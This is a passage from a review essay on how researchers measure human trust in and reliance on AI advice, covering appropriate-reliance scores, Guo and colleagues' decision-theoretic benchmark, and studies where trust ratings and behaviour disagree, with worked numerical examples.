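Fregosi and colleagues' score for appropriate reliance was 0.47 with calibrated confidence and 0.25 with miscalibrated confidence. The score is the share of cases in which the person ended up right although the AI was wrong, or replaced a wrong first answer with the AI's right one. Cases in which the person and the AI agreed also count if both were right and the person became more confident, or if both were wrong and the person became less confident. If both were right but the person was already completely confident,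 the case would not count because their confidence could not rise. A score of 0.47 therefore does not mean that people relied on the AI inappropriately in the other 53% of cases.

People followed the AI more when its advice was labelled high-confidence, which helped them when the advice was right and hurt them when it was wrong. They could not have known which labels were calibrated, so the results are not evidence that they responded to calibration. When advice was right, calibrated labels were always high-confidence and miscalibrated labels were always low-confidence. Fregosi and colleagues' index of how readily people rejected right advice was therefore almost the same for miscalibrated advice (6.29) as for low-confidence advice (5.96), and for calibrated advice (0.54) as for high-confidence advice (0.53).

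Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves. If the calibrated labels happened to fall on puzzles whose suggested answers were easy to check, accuracy would have risen more on those puzzles whatever the label. Shuffling the labels between puzzles would help with this, but recruiting more participants wouldn't. The experiment also can't show whether people would learn to ignore the labels of a system whose confidence was consistently misleading.

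### Reliance for reasons other than trust

People may use an aid to save work rather than because they trust it. In a study by Guznov and colleagues that Wischnewski and colleagues cite, people relied on a system more when their workload increased. If the participants in Jensen and colleagues' game delegated too many images to the weak detector because they were tired of checking them, their behaviour would look the same as over-trust.

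The consequences of each choice can have the same effect. Khan and Buck also report a laboratory experiment in which 57 people played a drone-flying game that warned them of possible system failures. The reliability of the warnings made no difference to how often people complied with them, and trust did not explain compliance either. One reason the researchers suggest is that ignoring a true warning led to 30 seconds of poor-quality video, while complying led to only 10. With those penalties, complying makes sense whenever the chance that a warning is true is above one in three, so a player could sensibly obey every warning while thinking that most were false.

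Checking also takes time, so it may be best to leave some outputs unchecked. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) questions whether it is worth much effort to find the one chocolate bar in several hundred that an AI has missed. If checking a bar took five seconds and the AI missed one faulty bar in every 300 it inspected, an inspector would spend 25 minutes finding each one. A test that counted every accepted error as over-reliance would penalise an inspector who skipped the check, even though the time saved might be worth more to the factory than finding the faulty bars.

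In a typical advice-taking experiment, participants lose very little by accepting a wrong answer. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers and found that many experiments did not fully include the elements of trust, such as vulnerability, and so may have measured something else. Over-reliance in such an experiment may mainly show that participants didn't care enough to check. That makes it weak evidence about trust, but still good evidence about how people behave in that situation, which is also common outside the laboratory.

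### Asking for a first answer

Researchers need people's first answers to tell whether the advice influenced them or they already agreed with it, but asking for a first answer changes the task. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it, which would make them look less reliant than they are in ordinary use. Having thought about the question before seeing the advice, they may also notice errors they would otherwise have missed. Wischnewski and colleagues mention a study in which forcing users to critically assess a system improved their calibration. Asking for a first answer may unintentionally have a similar effect.

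The effect could also go in the other direction. Someone who has just struggled with a puzzle and guessed may welcome any advice. Some people will also improve on a second look without help from the AI, which can be mistaken for good use of its advice. A control group that answers each question twice without advice would measure this improvement.

A concurrent protocol is closer to how people use many real systems, but researchers cannot see what each person would have answered alone. They can estimate this from a separate group that works without the AI. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions the AI gets wrong, 30% of people working alone make the same mistake, compared with 55% of those who see its advice. The advice then accounts for 25 points of the apparent over-reliance, and the other 30 points are mistakes people would have made without it. This works only for groups, because researchers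 cannot tell which of the people who agreed with the AI would have made the mistake anyway.

### Ratios that rest on a few cases

Relative self-reliance in the 100-case example depends on only seven cases. If a person's true chance of keeping a right answer against wrong advice is 70%, a score based on seven cases has a standard error of 17 percentage points. Relative AI reliance depends on 27 cases, so its standard error at the same rate would be 9 points.

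Few experiments ask each participant 100 questions. With 20 questions and the same error rates, a participant would face an average of 1.4 cases in which only they were right. About 23% of participants would face none, so their relative self-reliance would be undefined. A more accurate AI leaves researchers with less data on whether people would catch its mistakes. If the AI were right 98% of the time instead of 90%, about 75% of participants would have no score.

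Researchers can get more of these cases by using an AI that is often wrong, as Fregosi and colleagues did, but the cases were still scarce. If participants solved 26% of the puzzles alone, as in the pilot, each would have started with the right answer on only two or three of the ten puzzles with wrong advice. On the other seven or eight, a participant could switch from one wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer. That is reliance on bad advice, but relative self-reliance would not count it.

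People may be more suspicious of an AI that is wrong half the time, so their ability to resist its errors may not carry over to a more accurate one. Researchers can instead keep the AI's errors rare and pool the answers of many participants. But as with other group averages, a pooled relative self-reliance of 50% could mean that everyone resists half of the wrong advice they see, or that half of the participants resist all of it and the rest accept all of it.

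## Decision theory and the definition of ideal use

Most behavioural measures treat ideal use as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. All three views of appropriate reliance in the review by Raees and Papangelis sort cases by whether the advice turned out to be correct.

This standard can make a sensible decision look like a mistake. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, the AI's advice was right for half of the puzzles, while people working alone solved about a quarter. A participant who knew only those two figures would have done best to follow the advice every time, but would still have counted as over-relying on every puzzle where the advice was wrong.

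### Judging by outcome or by information

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the usual standard "outcome-graded reliance." Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded reliance," under which people should rely on the AI when they can expect it to outperform them, and on themselves otherwise.

One of their objections to grading decisions by outcome is that nobody can do it until the result is known. By that standard, a patient who chose the best doctor chose badly if the treatment failed. Identical decisions can also receive opposite grades. Suppose an AI recommends approving two loan applications with exactly the same details, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Graded by outcome, the loan officer was right to accept the first recommendation and wrong to accept the second. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) raises the same problem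 with counting "incorrect switches". Someone may stick to their own answer because it is more likely to be right than the AI's, and still turn out to be wrong.

To judge people's decisions by the information they had, a researcher must decide what information to count. A person might know only how accurate the AI has been in the past. They might also recognise the kinds of case it handles badly, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Or they might know that its errors are mostly of one type, such as false negatives, in which case they can accept its positive results and check the negative ones. Fok and Weld list these possibilities without settling on one. If a researcher assumes that people knew very little, real mistakes will be excused as reasonable decisions. Assuming that they knew a lot will instead lead the researcher to blame them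 for bad luck.

Researchers who judge by outcome avoid this choice, since they need only the correct answers. Harm also depends on outcomes, since a missed cancer harms the patient even if the doctor's decision was reasonable. Luck also matters less when researchers compare groups. If they randomly assign people to two versions of an interface that gives the same advice on the same cases, both groups face the same unforeseeable errors, so a difference in how often they accept those errors must come from the interface or from chance. But that difference doesn't show which group used the advice better, because a group that is simply more sceptical will reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice.

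The case for judging by outcome is strongest when people can check the advice. Some lawyers who use AI to draft court documents have filed citations to cases that do not exist (Williams, 2026, *From Process to Evidence*). A lawyer can look up a citation with standard tools, so it seems fair to judge them by whether a fake one got through. Williams points out that omissions are different. If a draft leaves out a precedent that the court must follow, nothing in the text points to the gap, and the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research.

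The two standards agree about fake citations, as long as "what could be known" includes what a person could have found out with reasonable effort. They also agree in one of Fok and Weld's examples, in which an AI reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Anyone can trace the path to see whether it works. (If it doesn't, they still have to find out whether another path exists.) No such check is available for a prediction that a defendant will be re-arrested, and the choice of standard matters most for decisions of this kind.

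### A benchmark for the best possible choice

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn the information-based standard into a set of measurements in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They treat a decision made with AI advice as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's. They then compare people's choices with those of an imaginary rational decision-maker. This decision-maker sees both answers and the details of the case, knows how often each source is right in cases like it, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. The experimenter sets the payoff, such as one point for each right answer.

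- Reliance level: γ = Pr(final answer is the AI's | the AI and the person disagree)
- Rational baseline: R₀ = max(E[S_AI], E[S_own])
- Rational benchmark: R = E[max(E[S_AI | v], E[S_own | v])]
- Value of rational complementation: Δ = R − R₀
- Reliance loss: (R − Rₘ) / Δ
- Discrimination loss: (Rₘ − B) / Δ

S_AI and S_own are the payoffs from the AI's answer and the person's own answer, E means the average, and v is the information available in a case. B is the average payoff the person actually achieved.

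The reliance level excludes cases in which the person's and the AI's answers match, because those cases don't show which answer the person followed. The baseline is the best performance possible from always using the same source, and the benchmark is the best possible from choosing case by case. The difference, Δ, is the potential gain from combining the person and the AI, and it can't be negative for someone who uses the information perfectly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead considers the gain over the person working alone. For an ideal user, that gain shrinks as the AI's information overlaps more with the person's, and as the person becomes more expert. Δ need not follow the same pattern, because its baseline is the better of the two sources. Δ is zero if the person knows nothing useful, and it can grow as they become able to correct some of the AI's errors.

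The appropriate level of reliance is that of the rational decision-maker. People over-rely if they follow the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would, and under-rely if they follow it less often.

A person can follow the AI as often as they should but in the wrong cases. To separate errors in how often people follow the AI from errors in when they follow it, Guo and colleagues imagine a second rational decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the participant did but can choose when. This decision-maker follows the AI in the cases where the AI's advantage over the person is greatest, and earns a payoff of Rₘ. The gap between R and Rₘ is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the gap between Rₘ and B is the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

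### The 34 disagreements

In the previous section's imaginary set of 100 yes-or-no cases, the person was right in 70 and the AI in 90. They agreed in 66 cases and were both right in 63 of them. They disagreed in the other 34, where the AI was right in 27 and the person in 7.

Suppose the AI's advice also comes with a confidence rating. In 24 of the 34 disagreements the rating is high, and the AI is right in 23 of them. In the other 10 the rating is low, and the AI is right in 4 and the person in 6. The best policy is to follow the high-confidence advice and ignore the rest, which gives 63 + 23 + 6 = 92 right answers. Always following the AI gives the baseline of 90, so the value of complementation is 2. The appropriate reliance level is 24 out of 34, or 71%.

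| Person | Reliance level | Right answers (B) | Best possible at that level (Rₘ) | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows only confident advice | 71% | 92 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows 24 pieces of advice regardless of confidence | 71% | 84.1 | 92 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Always follows | 100% | 90 | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| Never follows | 0% | 70 | 70 | 11 | 0 |
| Selective person from the previous section | 65% | 88 | 90.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

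The person in the second row follows the right amount of advice but chooses at random which advice to follow. Each piece of advice they follow has a 27 in 34 chance of being right, and each of their own answers that they keep has a 7 in 34 chance, so they can expect 63 + 24 × 27/34 + 10 × 7/34 = 84.1 right answers. Although their reliance is exactly at the appropriate level, they lose almost four times as much as the combination could have added. The person who always follows the AI is 29 percentage points above the appropriate level but loses only two answers.

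A discrimination loss of zero does not prove that someone can tell good advice from bad. People who always follow the AI, or never do, also have a loss of zero, because they don't choose which cases to follow it in.

The selective person illustrates a contradiction that led Guo and colleagues to propose the framework. This person gets 88 answers right and would have got 90 by always following the AI, which suggests under-reliance. But they also end up with half of the AI's wrong answers and reject only 8% of its right ones, which suggests over-reliance. Under the framework, they follow the AI slightly too rarely, and a little over half of their loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

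Judging by outcome would raise the standard from 92 to 97, because at least one of the two answers is right in 97 cases. By that standard, even the person who follows only the confident advice makes five mistakes, although nobody with the same information could expect to do better. They accept one confident error and reject four unsure answers that were right. Their over-reliance rate is 40%, because they share four of the AI's ten errors (including three that they made independently). Their relative AI reliance is 85% and their relative self-reliance is 86%.

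Ideal use depends on what information the person has. Someone who couldn't see how confident the AI was would do best to follow it every time, so 100% reliance would be appropriate for them but over-reliance for someone who could see its confidence.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Real cases rarely fall into two clear groups. When every case is a different text, researchers cannot observe how often each source is right on identical cases, so Guo and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds for the benchmark.

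For the upper bound, Guo and colleagues treat the experiment's data as the true distribution of cases. If every case is unique, the rational decision-maker then effectively knows which answer was right each time. In the 100-case example, the upper bound would be 97, and people would again be judged by hindsight. The person who followed only confident advice would have a reliance loss of 0.43 and a discrimination loss of 0.29, even though they used the information perfectly. For the lower bound, Guo and colleagues group similar cases, find which source does better in each group, and check that the result holds in data they had set aside. Grouping the example's cases by confidence would give a lower bound of 92.

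They applied the framework to three published experiments, using the upper bound for their main results. The losses they report probably include some errors that nobody could have avoided. They reached the same conclusions with the lower bound, so their conclusions are more secure than their estimates of the losses.

In the first experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Lai and Tan concluded that people performed better and trusted the AI more when it gave them more information. In the reanalysis, the AI alone did better than the people it advised in almost every condition, and the benchmark was only slightly above the AI's score. The people's answers contained almost no information that the AI lacked, so the experiment had little chance of showing that a person and an AI can do better together than either can alone. In most conditions Rₘ was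 below the AI's score, which implies that people followed the AI too rarely.

The reanalysis also found that two conditions with similar reliance losses differed in discrimination loss. The loss was smaller for people who saw the AI's overall accuracy than for people who saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people see when the AI was likely to do better than they would. This is possible, but the figure was the same for every review, so it could help people decide when to rely on the AI only if they combined it with something else, such as how sure they were of their own answers.

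The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the LSAT, an American law-school admission test, and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve performance further, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. These participants could therefore have gained a lot from help in spotting the AI's weak answers, but would have gained little from being taught to trust it less in general. Their performance with the AI was also only a small part of the way from the baseline to the benchmark.

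Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, and others answered first and then revised. The original analysis found no clear difference between the two groups. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a smaller reliance loss and a slightly larger discrimination loss, so answering first seems to have helped them to follow the AI about as often as they should, but not to choose when to follow it. This finding is more tentative than the others because the reliance level is defined relative to an unaided answer, which the people who saw the prediction straight away never gave.

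*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), which cites Guo and colleagues, compares how much useful information different decisions contain. In one experiment, the AI's predictions provided about 65% of the possible value, unaided human decisions about 15%, and decisions people made with the AI's help only about 30%. As in the LSAT result, having good advice available did not mean that people used it well. But these participants would have gained a great deal by deferring to the AI, whereas the LSAT participants would not have.

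### What the benchmark requires

The calculation depends on the payoffs. The example gave one point for each right answer, but suppose the cases are scans and missing a cancer is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm. In the ten unsure cases, where each side has a fair chance of being right, the best choice would be whichever answer was "cancer". The appropriate reliance level would then depend on how often the AI gave that answer. In many real decisions people haven't worked out what they want, and Benk and Sokol object that the framework works only when the problem is already settled.

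Researchers also need to know what people would have answered without the AI, which is hard to find out without changing how they treat the advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that the cases used to calculate the benchmark should be representative. If researchers select unusually hard cases, people may seem to have more or less to contribute than they would in practice.

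The rational decision-maker knows how often each source is right in every kind of case, and participants usually don't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* attributes any failure to benefit from an AI to the way people use it, but this follows only because its ideal user already knows how the AI's answers relate to the truth. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) drops that assumption. Without this knowledge, even a rational person finds it much harder to devise a rule that makes real use of the AI and is guaranteed to do better than ignoring it. Some of the gap between participants and the benchmark therefore comes from missing information, and better instructions or more practice might reduce it.

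People with a large discrimination loss may have misjudged when the AI was reliable or when they themselves were. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate these two errors, which call for different remedies.

The framework also allows only two choices, so it does not suit tasks such as estimating a house price, where people can settle on a figure between their own and the AI's. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proves that choosing between the two answers can never achieve complementarity. It must define complementarity more strictly than Guo and colleagues do, because the policy in the example scores 92, higher than both the AI's 90 and the person's 70.

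A last problem arises when combining the person and the AI gains nothing. Suppose the AI is right in 21 of the 24 confident disagreements and 6 of the 10 unsure ones. The best policy is now to follow it every time, so the benchmark and the baseline are both 90 and Δ is zero. The person who follows 24 pieces of advice at random still expects about 84 right answers, but their discrimination loss cannot be calculated because it is divided by Δ. If Δ were 0.1 instead, a loss of six answers would become a normalised loss of 60. The hotel-review experiment was close to this situation. Reporting losses in right answers, or in whatever unit the payoff uses, avoids the problem and is easier to understand.

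### When participants cannot know the best answer

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) draw a more general conclusion from the same theory in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers can call people's decisions biased or mistaken only if the experiment gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, at least in principle. If a participant takes an umbrella because of a forecast and it stays dry, the researcher should ask whether taking it was the best choice given the forecast and the scoring rule. The researcher should also have told the participant the scoring rule.

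In a hypothetical experiment, people decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate and that they will lose 50 cents for booking a delayed flight or for skipping one that leaves on time. They also see the AI's "confidence" in each prediction, but the researchers don't make clear what this number means, and they don't tell participants how common delays are. Participants who see explanations follow more of the AI's wrong predictions, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

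Participants can't know whether following the AI is wise without the missing figure, the share of flights that are delayed. Suppose that the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 10 flights in 100 are delayed, it correctly predicts 8 of the delays and wrongly predicts another 18, so a predicted delay has only a 31% chance of happening. Participants who knew only this would do best to book despite the warning. If half of all flights are delayed, the chance is 80% and they should heed the warning.

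The scoring rule matters as much. In another version of the example, booking a punctual flight earns 50 cents, booking a delayed one costs a dollar, skipping a punctual one costs 50 cents and skipping a delayed one earns 80 cents. Participants should then book only if the chance of a delay is below 36%, compared with 50% under the simpler rule. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% should therefore book under the simpler rule but not under this one. If the researchers don't explain the rule, participants will guess, and differences in their guesses will look like differences in judgement.

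Hullman and colleagues checked how often this happens in 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The framework applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of these gave participants enough information to find the best decision in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. Fourteen paid everyone a flat rate, which gave participants no financial reason to prefer one kind of error to another. The exact counts depend on the judgement of two coders, who divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, and some papers described their instructions poorly. Even so, a few disputed cases could not explain a shortfall this large.

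If participants aren't told how often flights are late and must rely on their own knowledge, as they do in real decisions, the study also tests whether their beliefs happen to match the data chosen for it. A frequent flyer could reason perfectly from years of experience and score badly because the researcher had picked an unusual set of flights. Hullman and colleagues recommend recording people's own predictions first and counting them as part of the available information, as Guo and colleagues do. They also stress that they don't expect anyone to behave like the rational decision-maker, who serves only as a fixed point of comparison.

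Under this rule, an underspecified experiment supports fewer conclusions but is still useful. If people randomly assigned to receive AI advice are more accurate than people without it, the advice improved their accuracy, regardless of what they had been told. If they accept half of the AI's wrong answers, those errors are real and may do harm outside the laboratory. But the researcher cannot conclude that participants should have known to reject those answers.

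The drone experiment by Okamura and Yamada comes close to meeting the requirement. Participants knew the drone's current reliability and people's average accuracy, so those who used the drone in a thunderstorm had good reason to know it was the worse choice. By contrast, participants in the Dalhousie experiments without feedback had little evidence that their aid was improving, so any who failed to rely on it more did not necessarily judge badly.

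## Studies that apply several measures to the same people

Researchers can ask the same people to rate their trust in a system, estimate its accuracy and decide when to use it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlated people's trust in automation with their dependence on it, and reported that the average correlation across people was "quite low". This suggests that the three measures don't all capture one underlying thing, because if they did, the people who rated a system highest would also use it most.

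Measures that rank individuals differently can still show the same difference between groups. For example, making an aid less reliable may lower everyone's trust in it and use of it, even if the person in each group who trusts it most is not the one who uses it most.

### Trust scores and real choices

*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), a study from a US defence research institute, shows both patterns. It tested whether scores on a questionnaire called TOAST (Trust of Automated Systems Test) match what people do. TOAST has nine statements, four about whether the person understands the system and five about how well it performs. The 294 participants sorted pictures of bullets and empty casings, with an optional aid that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. First they decided, one item at a time, whether to leave the sorting to the aid. Then they decided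 for blocks of four items, knowing that each error in a block would lose them between 1 and 100 points. They filled in TOAST before, between and after these two phases.

The groups differed in the expected direction on both measures. During the first phase, scores fell among people with the 60% aid and did not change significantly among people with the 90% aid. People with the 60% aid also did more of the sorting themselves.

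Across individuals, however, the correlation between the final TOAST score and reliance was only −0.03. Porter and Fealing suggest that the random order of the penalties may have obscured a relationship, since people who started with a 50-point penalty risked far more than those who started with a 1-point penalty.

The reliance score seems a bigger problem. It was the slope of each person's choices, meaning how much more often the person sorted by hand as the penalty rose. Someone who always used the aid and someone who never used it would both have a slope of zero, so the correlation does not test whether people who trusted the aid more also used it more.

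These slopes must also have been very noisy, because each person made at most 15 choices. On average, the share of people sorting by hand rose from 56% when the penalty for an error was 1 point to 66% when it was 100 points. For someone who sorted by hand about two-thirds of the time, the fitted rise over that range would have a standard error of about 43 percentage points from chance alone, four times the average rise.

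The bonus may have weakened the link further. To earn it in the second phase, people with the 90% aid could lose no more than 10 points, but they would have lost about 110 on average if they had left all 15 blocks to the aid. Anyone who wanted the bonus and could tell a bullet from a casing therefore had good reason to do most of the work by hand, however much they trusted the aid. Only 36 of the 294 participants earned the bonus.

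### Questionnaires that predict other questionnaires

Trust scores predict what people say better than what they do. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for people who use generative AI, describes a three-item trust scale by McGrath and colleagues that responded to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it, which is also a self-report. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants made 120 decisions with automated advice and then filled in several questionnaires. Trust correlated strongly with how usable they found the system, but the study reports no comparable correlation between trust and correct use of the advice. People who like a system, or who tend to give high ratings, will score high on both the trust and usability questionnaires.

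*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) did find a link between trust and behaviour. Scores on a trust questionnaire had a correlation of 0.43 with how often people followed the AI's advice, which accounts for 18% of the variance, and 0.26 with how often they used its explanations. But the study also reports negative correlations between trust and agreement, from −0.17 to −0.35, within each of three explanation conditions. Both results could be right only if differences between the conditions outweighed the negative correlations within them. A difference in how the researchers coded the variables seems likelier to me, so the 0.43 needs confirming.

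Even a perfectly accurate trust score might predict agreement poorly. One participant commented, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", and a distrustful person who checks a correct answer ends up agreeing with it, just as a trusting person does.

### Miscalibrated confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found a clear case in which trust ratings and behaviour led to different conclusions. They asked 126 people to choose which of three places a city photo came from. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence differed between groups. Participants rated their trust after practice tasks and before the tasks used to measure their behaviour.

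| AI's average confidence | Trust in its predictions | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 4.99 | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 5.17 | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 5.22 | 70% | 7.2 points |

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but behaviour did, and both groups with a miscalibrated AI gained less from its help. A researcher who had collected only ratings might have concluded that miscalibrated confidence does no harm.

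The measures are still compatible. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% of people with the underconfident one noticed that its confidence was wrong. People who take confidence scores at face value will follow an AI that reports 80% confidence more often than one that reports 60%, even if they trust the two equally.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on its answers. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. Compared with the first experiment, trust in the overconfident AI's predictions fell from 5.22 to 4.42. People accepted fewer of its wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones, and the gain in accuracy did not improve significantly. In the first experiment behaviour had changed without the ratings, and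 here the ratings fell without any clear benefit. (Li and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, so some of the fall could reflect different participants.)

Trust in the underconfident AI's predictions also fell, from 4.99 to 4.42, which is odd because these participants had just learned that it was more accurate than its confidence scores suggested. They may have rated it lower because those scores were wrong, or people without feedback may have assumed that it was right more than 70% of the time. Asking both groups to estimate its accuracy as a percentage would help show which explanation is correct.

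### Better calibration without better decisions

Behavioural measures can also disagree with one another. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, left out trust ratings because earlier work suggested that they are a poor guide to behaviour. Their 72 participants used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave their own answer and then chose whether to use a model's prediction instead. Half of them saw the model's confidence for each case. Half of those who saw it, and half of those who did not, had to choose without seeing the model's prediction.

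People who saw the confidence figures used the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who did not see them used it about equally often at every level. Zhang and colleagues count this as better trust calibration, but final accuracy did not improve.

Their explanation is that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. People had usually already given the same answer as the model when its confidence was high, and their own answers were no better than the model's when its confidence was low.

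The experiment also had little chance of detecting an improvement. People were right 65% of the time alone and the model 75%, so always using the model would add only 10 points over never using it. If the extra switches were of average quality, a 20-point rise in switching would add about 2 points to accuracy. With 36 people in each half of the experiment and 40 cases per person, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so the experiment would usually miss a real gain of that size.

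In a follow-up, nine new people saw an explanation of each prediction. Zhang and colleagues compared them with people from the first experiment who had seen either the confidence figures or no extra information. The type of information significantly affected the switch rate (p = 0.03) but not the agreement rate (p = 0.54). The groups were tiny, but we would expect a weaker effect on agreement even with larger groups. For example, if a person and a model initially agree on 80 of 100 cases, and the person switches in 60% of the disagreements instead of 30%, the agreement rate rises only from 86% to 92%.

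### A kinder detector

In the image-delegation game by Jensen and colleagues, people thought the detector with the humanlike style was more benevolent but did not hand it more images. The style did not make the detector more accurate, so if the researchers had collected only the benevolence ratings, they might have reported that a humanlike style creates unwarranted trust. They might have reported that style has no effect on trust if they had collected only the delegation figures.

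Each conclusion would go too far. Benevolence is a belief about a system's motives, close to what Lee and See call purpose. Good motives would not help a detector find more dangerous vehicles, so the players had no reason to act on this belief. But it could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to tell a chatbot about their debts.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found something similar with conversational AI. The experiment varied the AI's warmth and how far it tailored its replies to the user. In each condition, between 38% and 44% of participants went from approving an expert opinion to rejecting it after talking to the AI. Of the kinds of trust the study measured, only trust in the AI's competence significantly predicted reliance (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, p = 0.04), and the study found no evidence that warmth affected reliance through trust. The result for competence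 is weak evidence because its p-value is close to 0.05 and it was one of several tests, but it fits the idea that people act on perceived competence when the task is to get an answer right.

### Why the measures disagree

The measures may capture different things. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of 30 measures, sorts them by whether they capture people's beliefs about a system's trustworthiness, their attitude of trust, or the risks they take because they trust it. It also describes Lee and Moray's proposal that people rely on a system when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves.

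That proposal alone would limit the correlation between trust and reliance. Suppose reliance is exactly proportional to trust minus self-confidence, and that trust and self-confidence vary equally between people and are uncorrelated. The correlation between trust and reliance is then 1/√2, or 0.71, even with perfect measurement. Other influences would lower it further. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists the aid's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and earlier experience with the aid alongside trust. To test this explanation, researchers can also measure self-confidence and see whether trust and self-confidence together predict reliance much better than trust alone.

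Noise is another possibility. If c₁ and c₂ are the shares of the variance in two measures that reflect real differences between people, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(c₁ × c₂)

If the true correlation is 0.5, a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.9 and a behavioural score with a reliability of 0.3 would show an observed correlation of only 0.26. Researchers can check for noise in the behavioural score by scoring each person's odd and even trials separately. If the two halves barely correlate, a low correlation with trust is weak evidence that trust and behaviour are unrelated. Porter and Fealing's slopes might well fail this check. Noise is a less likely explanation for Li and colleagues' first experiment, because the same trust questions detected falls of 0.6 to 0.8 points in the second.

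Payoffs and workload can also drive behaviour directly. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how a harder task could make people depend on an aid more, because they need the help, but trust it less, because they see it make more mistakes. Measures of trust and dependence would then disagree even if both were perfect. A study could test for direct effects by randomly varying the penalties or the time pressure while keeping the aid and the cases the same. If people's use of the aid changes but their trust ratings and accuracy estimates do not, the penalties or time pressure are responsible. Porter and Fealing's penalties changed people's choices, but participants did not rate their trust at each penalty level, so we can't tell whether their trust changed too.

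One experiment could test all three explanations by varying the aid's accuracy and the penalties, giving each person enough trials to be scored twice, and asking people about their self-confidence.

### What to conclude from a conflict

Researchers often recommend combining trust ratings with measures of behaviour. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) do so in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a review of six studies, few of which measured what people did after an AI made errors. In one that did, by Klingbeil and colleagues, trust ratings fell more than reliance after errors. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, higher risk affected stated trust more than reliance.

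Fike and colleagues see the first result as a sign that people adjust their behaviour too little. They may be right, but comparing the size of a fall in ratings with the size of a fall in reliance requires a common scale. Both responses could also be correct, because an aid that gets worse deserves less trust but may still be right more often than the person using it.

Combining measures can also cause problems, because one measure can interfere with another. Holland and colleagues asked people for a first answer so that they could count switches, and they suggest that this may have changed how people saw the aid's advice. That could help explain why trust ratings did not change as they had in the earlier experiment. Extra measures also produce more false positives. With five independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one reaches significance at the 5% level is 23%.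 Averaging the measures into a single score would avoid this, but it would hide disagreements between them. *Beyond AI Literacy* argues for keeping trust, reliance and dependency separate, which seems right.

More measures won't help much unless researchers decide beforehand what each is for. A claim that people will make fewer harmful mistakes needs behavioural evidence, and better trust ratings cannot replace it. To show that people understand a system's accuracy, researchers need participants' estimates of that accuracy. Trust ratings are the best evidence of how people feel about a system, and those feelings may affect whether they keep using it after the experiment.

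A conflict between measures can be informative. If people estimate an aid's accuracy correctly but use it badly, telling them its accuracy again is unlikely to help. They may be unable to tell which answers are wrong, as the weak links Merritt and colleagues found between calibration and performance would suggest. Alternatively, the payoffs may favour what they are doing. If people use the aid well but misjudge its accuracy, their good results may not last when the aid changes. If an intervention raises trust ratings but reliance stays the same, people's opinion of the system has improved, but there is no evidence yet of over-reliance.

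## Evidence from everyday use of language models and agents

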